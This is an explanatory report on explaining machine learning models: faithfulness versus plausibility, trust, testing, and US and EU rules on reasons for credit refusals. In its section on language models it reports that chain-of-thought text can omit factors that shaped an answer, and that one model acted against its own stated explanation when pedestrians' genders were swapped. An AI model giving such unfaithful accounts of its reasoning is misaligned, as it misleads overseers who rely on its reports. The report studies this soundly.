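# Explanation methods as evidence that a model is reliable and lawful

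## What an explanation of a model is

A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers are set using examples. To build one for lending, a developer gathers records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs fit the records well. The rule for scoring a new application is contained in these numbers, of which there may be a handful or many billions, and no programmer writes it. An explanation of a model is an account, meant for people, of why the model gives its outputs or how it arrives at them. Banks, courts, hospitals and the authorities that supervise them ask for explanations when they must judge whether a model is reliable, fair and lawful.

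A fictional applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank enters her income, debts and repayment record into a learned model, which returns a low score, and the bank refuses her. She wants to know why, and so do the loan officer who has to sign the refusal, the bank's staff who check its models, and a regulator who suspects that the model unlawfully disadvantages some group of people.

If the model were a short scorecard, the bank could begin to answer all of these questions by printing it. Often it cannot, because the model is a "black box". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives that term two senses: a function too complicated for any human to understand, and a function that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of calculation, are black boxes of the first kind even when anyone can download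 them. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is secret but not especially complex. Experts designed it by hand, and although it takes more than 130 inputs, Rudin judges from its documentation that people could read the model if the company published it.

A neural network that the bank licenses from a vendor would be opaque on both counts, even to the bank. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey in which half of the responding financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, because other companies had built it. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, adds a third source of opacity, technical illiteracy. An applicant who cannot read formulas will not understand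 even a published one. The term "black-box model" will refer only to models that are opaque because of complexity or secrecy, since an expert can make up for the applicant's lack of training.

The other terms are less settled, and two official sources use the main ones in opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the two words the other way round. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. They also quote US bank regulators, who define explainability in terms of how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is closer to NIST's definition. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

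In this report, a model is "interpretable" if a person can read it directly, and an "explanation" is any account of a model's outputs or workings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the terms similarly, treating interpretability as a property of a model and explanation as a broad category of accounts. These definitions make the word "explainability" unnecessary.

### Kinds of explanation

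An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on those data.

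When a model offers nothing so short, a separate procedure can produce an account of its output after training, called a post hoc explanation. One common form, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. For the refused applicant, it might attribute most of the low score to her debts. The number depends on a reference, which is the input the method compares her case with, such as an approved applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most such numbers record associations, and that using them to predict the effect of changing a feature requires assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) points out that an attribution shows which features mattered but not how the model used them.

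A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) requires the change to be minimal. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with somewhat less debt. Rudin objects that the "minimal" change may differ between people. One applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt, while another may find it easier to get a better-paid job.

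Language models can also explain themselves. A user can ask a model why it gave an answer, and many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text may set out a valid path to the answer without recording the computation that produced it, and *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that it can omit factors that affected the result. Even so, in the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its explanations, which in the best cases corrected about a third of their wrong predictions. In the same experiments, one model explained its choice in a question about a car and pedestrians, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

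Researchers can also examine a model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability (an established name that uses "interpretability" in a looser sense) is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts with identifiable functions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the products of this work as circuits, features and information pathways. If the bank's model were a neural network, a researcher might search its layers for a quantity that tracks the applicant's neighbourhood, and then study how later layers use it.

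Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations with customers and global ones with developers, validators and regulators. Attributions and counterfactuals are usually local. *From Features to Actions* (2026) lists them alongside a standard global tool, the partial dependence plot. This is a curve that shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. The rule list from Florida is both local and global, since a reader can see which rule applied to a given person and also see all the others.

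An explanation of one decision and an explanation of the model's average behaviour cannot replace each other. Debt may have determined the applicant's result even though repayment records determine most results, so a regulator who generalised from her explanation would misjudge the model. Conversely, if a feature raises some people's scores and lowers others', its average curve can be nearly flat, and the applicant would wrongly conclude from it that the feature had not affected her score.

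### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its reader and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

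Their example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Suppose the bank trained one on experienced loan officers' refusal letters and used it to write to the applicant. Her letter would read well and would probably mention heavy debts, because such letters often do. But nothing in the generator's training ties the letter to the lending model, which may have lowered her score for a different reason. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the application form has a free-text box and, through some accident of the training data, the model lowers the score for every comma in it. An accurate report of this would seem absurd to the applicant and the loan officer, but it would be very valuable to the bank.

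An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, and anyone who took the second model for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first uses race as an input.

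An explanation's usefulness is not a reliable sign that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer. It is designed to highlight random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Readers find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept right answers more often and make better decisions than they would without the highlighting. Yet the highlighting never reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect. They also hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation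 would not need it.

One quality can even improve while the other gets worse. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models explain their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would pick out. But these edits were less faithful, because they did worse at changing the model's own decision. Someone who chose between the prompts by reading the edits would have chosen the one that produced less faithful explanations.

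Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models escape the problem because they supply explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs verification. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a language-processing network that set how much it draws on each word. Researchers had treated these as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because attention weights are one part of a large network, and anyone who reads them as an explanation must assume that the rest of the network does not invalidate that reading. A list of three rules requires no such assumption, since the rules are the whole model.

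Rudin goes further and argues that every explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, since one with perfect fidelity would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. That is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but a local statement such as "With less debt she would have been approved" can be exactly true of the model while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Jacovi and Goldberg also start from this loss of information, but they conclude more mildly that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. Even this is hard to establish, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures that may capture different things, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)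 still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Reliability, faithfulness and trust

A reader of the bank's explanation can easily confuse the model's reliability, the explanation's faithfulness, and their own trust in either. Reliability is how consistently the model's outputs are correct in the conditions where it is used. To assess it, the bank has to compare scores with what borrowers later do, and the explanation is not part of that comparison. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the model, regardless of what borrowers do. Trust is the reader's confidence in the model or the explanation.

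A reliable or unreliable model can come with a faithful or unfaithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a language model may answer wrongly and still give a faithful account of the reasoning behind its answer. Likewise, the lending model that counts commas would be unreliable even with an accurate report of how it decides. A reliable model can also come with a letter that gives invented reasons for its decision.

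There is some experimental evidence that the faithfulness of a model's explanations can also change while its fairness does not. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the Convention a case involved. They then added a training penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes. Over five repetitions, neither the model's performance nor the disparities between demographic groups changed. The feature attributions got worse, because the words they ranked highest became less able to reproduce the prediction alone. A control with shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the content of the stereotypes was not the cause. The study covers one model and one collection of cases, but it is enough to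 show that an auditor cannot infer a change in fairness from a change in explanation quality.

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies that attitude. People often trust models that lack this property. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) makes the distinction more exact. On its account, a person always trusts a model to keep a particular contract, such as scoring accurately or not discriminating, and a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust also exists only where the person has something to lose. The loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves.

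Trust is then warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. If the trust came from an attractive screen design, it won't fall, and it was unwarranted from the start, even if the original model was good and the user came to no harm. Explanations can also produce unwarranted trust. The bank's letter generator would write equally smooth letters for a good lending model and a bad one, so any trust those letters inspire is unwarranted.

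An explanation can therefore also succeed by lowering trust. Jacovi and Miller count warranted distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explanation, and they describe a model that is right only half the time. Suppose an explanation shows that its errors follow a pattern, so that it tends to be right about some groups of applicants and wrong about others. The model has not improved, but the loan officer can now tell when to follow it and when to overrule it. A general feeling of confidence or suspicion would not have produced this appropriate reliance.

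The applicant is in a worse position than the officer because she sees only one decision and one letter, and has nothing to compare them with. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that a person who relies on an explanation must still trust the developer to have described accurately how the system works. An applicant who doubted the model must therefore decide whether to trust the people who wrote to her.

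## Why verification may need explanations, and the case for testing alone

A bank can check much about its lending model without any explanation. It can compare scores with later repayments, compare approval rates between groups, or change one entry on a form to see whether the decision changes. These are all tests, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who also wants an explanation has to say what the tests miss.

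### The argument for explanations

The usual answers form a single argument. A model's "reasons" here are just the features that led to its output and how it combined them.

1. For some requirements, such as fairness or safety in unforeseen cases, nobody can write down a complete test.
2. The data on which people test a model may differ from the conditions in which they use it.
3. Some laws forbid a decision-maker to act on certain reasons, whatever the result.
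4. A person can contest a decision only if someone tells her its grounds.
5. In each of these cases tests leave a gap, and to close it somebody has to know the model's reasons. If nobody can read the model, only an explanation can supply them.
6. Therefore anyone who must verify that a black-box model is reliable, fair and lawful needs explanations as well as tests.

The first premise comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which calls the problem incompleteness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. If several sensors give slightly different positions for a missile, engineers are uncertain where it is but can quantify the likely error. They can't quantify incompleteness, because something is missing from the statement of the problem. For example, a clinical system might aim to lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will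 keep up the treatment, or a developer might protect the groups she has thought of and overlook a bias she never anticipated. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt that anyone could list every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory.

Their remedy assumes that people can recognise a bad reason they could not have specified in advance. This is often plausible. No developer would think to test whether a lending model counts commas, but anyone who learned that it did would know something had gone wrong. But a reader who does not know that most of a district's residents share one ethnicity will see nothing wrong when an explanation mentions the district. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps in a specification visible. They also exempt some systems from needing explanations, namely those whose errors do little harm and those validated by long study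 and use, such as aircraft collision avoidance. A lender with decades of repayment records might claim the second exemption for its predictions of default, but hardly for its fairness.

Unforeseen conditions cause trouble even when the requirement is clear. A model that depends on a spurious feature will pass any test drawn from the data it learned from, because the feature predicts the answer there too. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers this threat to generalisation one of the two main reasons why opacity matters in medical models. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes how Tesla's software misidentified the full moon as an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. If engineers had known that the software relied on colour and roundness, one of them might have thought of the moon. But Buijsman admits that once the error had occurred, they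 could guess its cause without looking inside the network. An explanation would have helped most before the failure, and in some known cases explanations have exposed a fault in time.

The third premise holds even if every number looks right. A lender could refuse some people because of their ethnicity and approve enough others from the same group to keep approval rates equal across groups. An auditor who looked only at the rates would find nothing wrong, yet the lender would have treated the refused applicants in the way such a law forbids. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a related worry among insurance supervisors, that biases in complex models may go undetected.

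### The right to contest a decision

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, develops the fourth premise into a moral right. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is being able to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, which include lenders wherever people need credit to carry out their plans. She argues that a right to explanation exists if explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

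One alternative is to give people evidence of wrongdoing without an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family. With the same limited evidence, they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it did so, and therefore would not know they had grounds for a complaint.

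Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people the rules in outline, the reasons for those rules, general information about how to satisfy them, and free experts to help. She does not require an account of the computation behind each decision. She cites an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without any explanation of their own case. So one accurate sentence about the general rule may help people contest a decision more than a page of attributions would.

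Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), accept the interest but deny that it supports a general right. They argue that when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, explanations reliable and checkable enough for self-advocacy would make the decisions less accurate. They would still require explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust, and those grounds probably cover most loan refusals. *No right to an explanation*, a philosophical article, goes further and denies the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

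Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects from the opposite side. To contest a decision, a person must find a specific point of disagreement in the reasoning that produced it. A post hoc explanation offers only a substitute for that reasoning, so the person ends up disputing the substitute. This is a good objection to explanations that come from a second, simpler model, but it does not work against "With less debt she would have been approved", because the bank can confirm that sentence by running the lending model itself.

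### The case for testing alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments succeed, and that it makes little sense to hold AI to a standard medicine does not meet. On this view, if doctors choose an explainable model over a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

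Requiring explanations is less certain to reduce accuracy than London suggests. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability and did not find one. A post hoc explanation also leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, so London's argument counts against banning unexplained models but hardly at all against asking for an explanation. The comparison with aspirin is also weak in two ways. Aspirin acts on the same enzyme in every hospital, whereas a learned model may depend on how one hospital labels its scans and fail in the next. The law also forbids lenders to select by ethnicity, but it places no such limit on how a painkiller works. London's case is strong where conditions are stable and only the outcome matters.

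Computational reliabilism gives the same attitude a basis in the theory of knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for Trust* for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a person may trust a simulation's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view to algorithms in general. The justification comes from outside the algorithm, through formal checks, measured performance, the competence of the experts involved and the standards of their field. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to a system that recommends chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose without knowing how the system arrived at it.

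A reliabilist can add that an explanation is also the output of a procedure, and whoever believes it relies on that procedure to be faithful. If the applicant may believe her explanation because the method has done well in tests, then the bank may believe the model's score because the model has done well in tests. I see no way to avoid this conclusion about belief, but Buijsman points out that the bank also needs to be justified in acting on what it believes. Even if the bank is justified in believing that the applicant will probably default, it does not follow that the bank may refuse her if the model inferred the default from her ethnicity.

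Judging reliability in Durán's sense also depends on knowing the reasons for a system's outputs. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well in a technical test of accuracy and still not count as reliable, because experts know that the structure of a face does not indicate criminality. The experts can make this judgement because the face is the system's only input. If it had several hundred inputs, they could not do so without knowing which ones drove the score.

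A reliable model also doesn't guarantee reliable decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow its advice. In an experiment by Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman describes, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, since they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Buijsman takes this as an argument for explanations, but the argument is weak so far, because he also reports that attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in most such experiments.

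The preference for testing still has supporters. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, want experts to certify models by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They criticize post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but allow for interpretable models and the use of explanation tools in debugging. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a more moderate position, suggesting that financial supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as a floor on the capital requirement the model can produce.

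### A double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people hold machines to a higher standard than each other. Human decision-makers have poor access to their own thinking and often supply reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely blame an applicant's debts when it was her accent that put him off, yet nobody requires him to explain how his brain reached the decision. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should be held to the same standard as the officer. They should have to give the kind of reasons people give one another, but not explain their internal workings. Human judgement may not deserve more lenient treatment anyway. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate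 statistical methods.

Buijsman replies that a human explanation can be useful without perfectly recording the officer's thinking, because colleagues can judge the stated reasons and overrule him. Vredenburgh adds that institutions already owe people reasons in many areas. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, employers should record the reasons for what they do. She thinks the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict, since software can now explain them easily. That is too optimistic, because explanations that are easy to produce are often the ones whose faithfulness is in doubt.

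There are better reasons to treat the officer and the model differently. A fault in the model affects everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only the people who come to his desk. But the bank can run the model a thousand times with one entry changed, which it cannot do with the officer. A stricter standard for machines therefore seems fair, but it might well consist of more testing. Zerilli and colleagues accept the demand for reasons and object only to the level of detail demanded.

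Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues against the fifth premise. As Buijsman summarises her, she takes three problems that explanations are supposed to solve and offers a substitute for each. A decision-maker who needs justification can rely on the model's reliability. One who has to combine her own judgement with the model's needs to know only which features the model used. Someone who suspects discrimination can identify a bias by comparing outcomes between groups, then correct it with known techniques. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives her some support by arguing that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, so a demand for it may not specify anything unless the term is defined. The second substitute is itself a minimal explanation. The claim about discrimination matters most, and a worked example can test it.

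### Two lenders with the same approval rates

Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Both lenders approve 600 people from A and 450 from B, and neither lender's model takes ethnicity as an input.

The income lender approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 a year, which happens to be 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The district lender uses repayment records, which are equally good in both groups, but it sets a higher bar for people who live in the south of the city. In the north 65% of applicants clear the bar, and in the south 40% do. Of the applicants from group A, 800 live in the north and 200 in the south, and for group B it is the other way round. The approvals are then:

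- Group A: 0.65 × 800 + 0.40 × 200 = 520 + 80 = 600
- Group B: 0.65 × 200 + 0.40 × 800 = 130 + 320 = 450

Southerners repay just as often as northerners with the same record. The model learned the higher bar from the decisions of former loan officers, who were harder on group B, so the district is a stand-in for ethnicity.

An outcome test compares the approval rates. Vredenburgh mentions that US regulators, as a rule of thumb for hiring, treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is 80% or less of the most successful group's rate. Here the ratio is 45/60, or 75%, so both lenders fail by that measure, and by the same margin. The test is useful because both lenders now have to justify themselves, but it cannot distinguish between them.

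An auditor can refine the test by comparing people who are alike in some respect. The table is based on the assumption that, within each group, income is unrelated to district or repayment record.

| Applicants compared | Income lender: A / B | District lender: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% / 45% | 60% / 45% |
| Income of 30,000 or more | 100% / 100% | 60% / 45% |
| Income below 30,000 | 0% / 0% | 60% / 45% |
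| Northern district | 60% / 45% | 65% / 65% |
| Southern district | 60% / 45% | 40% / 40% |

Each lender's gap disappears when the auditor compares people who are alike on the feature that lender uses. Among people with similar incomes, the income lender shows no gap but the district lender does, and among people from the same district the result is reversed. To choose between these comparisons, she has to judge whether income and district are acceptable grounds for a loan decision, and she can't learn that from approval rates. Krishnan's substitute falls short because the auditor can use the distribution of outcomes to identify a disparity, but she still has to find out where it comes from.

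She learns more by changing one attribute at a time. She cannot change ethnicity, because neither model takes it as an input, so she learns very little from a lender's claim that its model "does not see" ethnicity. When she raises an applicant's income from 28,000 to 31,000, the income lender switches from refusal to approval and the district lender's decision stays the same. When she changes southern applicants' recorded region to the north, the district lender approves another 25 in every 100, those whose records fall between the two bars. The income lender's decisions do not change, and she now knows what each model depends on.

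By testing, the auditor has also produced a counterfactual explanation, "With a northern address she would have been approved." Advocates of testing and advocates of explanation are therefore partly disagreeing about what to call the same procedure.

Changing one input at a time can still miss a dependence. Suppose the district lender also records each applicant's bank branch and old school, and applies the higher bar when at least two of the three are southern. If an applicant's entries are all southern or all northern, changing any one of them doesn't change the decision. The auditor would wrongly conclude that district, branch and school make no difference for these applicants. She could change two or three inputs at once, but a model with 130 inputs has 8,385 pairs and 357,760 triples, and many of the altered applications would describe people who could not exist.

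The remaining role of an explanation is to identify which attributes deserve suspicion and how the model combines them. The auditor can then confirm this with a few well-chosen tests. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would include only districts, branches and schools. To show that these stand in for ethnicity, the auditor needs facts from outside the model: who lives in the south, whether southerners default more often, and whose decisions the model learned from. She would also need to consult the law to determine whether the income lender's rule is lawful, since a neutral rule with unequal effects may itself need a justification.

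### What testing can settle

Testing can determine how often a model errs on cases like those in the test, whether it errs more often for one group, and whether a specific change to an application alters the decision. Once data from a new population are available, testing can also show that the model no longer works there. An explanation can at most suggest what to test for each of these questions.

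Testing cannot settle how the model will behave in conditions that nobody has sampled, or whether the list of requirements is complete. In lending, it can also miss wrongful refusals, because the bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. A model that wrongly refuses a whole class of good borrowers can therefore keep an excellent record on the loans it does make. To discover the error by testing, the bank would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects. An explanation cannot show whether those people would repay either, but it can show which features the refusals depend on. The bank can then check whether those features predict default among the borrowers it approved.

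Testing also cannot settle whether a reason is acceptable, and a test result that stays in the bank's files gives the applicant no grounds to contest a refusal. But she may not need an explanation of the model to contest it. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose model automatically pays out claims with high scores. Employees decide all the other claims without seeing any advice from the model, so a person can give reasons for every rejection. If the bank worked this way, the applicant could argue with the officer who refused her. Somebody would still have to check whose applications the model approves automatically and whose it leaves to the officer, because the model could discriminate at that step.

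## What the law requires an explanation to say

The law often requires a lender to give refused applicants reasons or information, so the lender cannot test its model instead of explaining it. These laws differ in what the explanation must say about the model. If the lender writes that an applicant's debts lowered her score, that is true only if the model used her debts in that way, whereas a letter saying only that an automated system scored her application is true whatever the system did with her data. A law can require an explanation to be faithful to the model only if it requires statements that would be false if the model worked differently.

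### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, sets out how lenders must comply. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either state the principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to receive them.

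The Federal Reserve (1999), then responsible for the regulation, gave two purposes for the notices. They enable some recipients to identify and remedy credit problems, and they may help to detect unlawful discrimination. Invented reasons would defeat both purposes. An applicant who wants to remedy a problem needs to hear about something she can change, such as her debts, while someone looking for discrimination needs to hear about anything suspicious, including things the applicant can't change.

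The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, as quoted in a post in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a creditor may not simply refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the creditor may list only factors that the system scored. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example of such a factor.

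A lender that sends a notice is therefore claiming that its model used the listed factors and that no omitted factor mattered as much. If a count of commas were a principal reason for a refusal, the lender would have to report it, because the regulation makes no exception for reasons that sound implausible.

The regulation otherwise requires little. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. It also need not give a set number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. An accurate notice can therefore leave the applicant unsure what to change.

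The regulation also does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant with different groups of other applicants, and it allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either. The two methods can pick out different factors for the same refusal, so a creditor can comply without claiming that its list is the only correct one. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. A neural network may produce only a total, in which case the bank first has to divide that total among the inputs. Its notice will be accurate only if the division reflects how the network produced the total.

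Loan officers who decide by judgement must meet the same standard, so their reasons must relate to what they actually reviewed in the applicant's record. An officer who makes up reasons afterwards breaks this rule, though that would be hard to prove. Many lenders combine a model with an officer, and the CFPB then requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the notice must list what the officer considered, even if the model considered some of the same things. If her score falls in a middle band and the officer refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

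An accurate explanation does not meet the legal requirement if it explains the wrong model. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five in some cases. The CFPB warns that this disclosure does not satisfy the ECOA. The applicant is entitled to the reasons for the lender's decision, even if the factors accurately describe a credit bureau's score.

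In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that creditors may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against ticking the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the underlying duties did not depend on them, and the CFPB's comments on accuracy remain in place. The regulation's Appendix C, quoted in another BankersOnline post, also states that checking the closest listed factor is not enough if the creditor used a different one. For instance, a creditor that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

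### Unequal effects and unequal treatment

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Regulation B's term for the standard covering disparate impact was the "effects test". The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the NCLC, a consumer law organisation.

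The CFPB removed it in a final rule published in April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the rule states that the ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently on prohibited grounds, and they must still give adverse action notices. The agency's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes to disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the notices.

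The change affects the two lenders with the same approval rates. On the CFPB's reading, the disparity between their groups no longer violates the ECOA, however weak the lender's justification. The income lender would therefore not be liable under that act, but the district lender might be if it used the district because of its residents' ethnicity. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) concludes that a lender's risk now depends less on statistical outcomes than on how it makes and documents its decisions.

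The new rule thus narrows liability but gives more weight to evidence of why a model produced its decision. Even with that evidence, intention is hard to identify in a learned model. The district lender's current staff may never have thought about ethnicity, since the model learned its higher bar from former officers. A court would have to decide whose intention counts.

It would be premature for banks to stop comparing outcomes. The NCLC argues that the CFPB's position contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will follow the CFPB.

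### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies well beyond credit. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that determines how and why her data are processed, must provide this information.

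This arrangement left a possible gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The company that refuses the customer may not know how the score was calculated, and the company that calculated it can claim that it made no decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into or end a contract. When a third party does so, the agency must provide the explanation.

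In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU settled what a credit agency must explain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. There was also evidence that it was untrue, because the score and other information Dun & Bradstreet sent CK suggested very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to her refusal.

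The Austrian court that had to enforce the decision appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. He said the company had to give her at least her personal data, the formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also had to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

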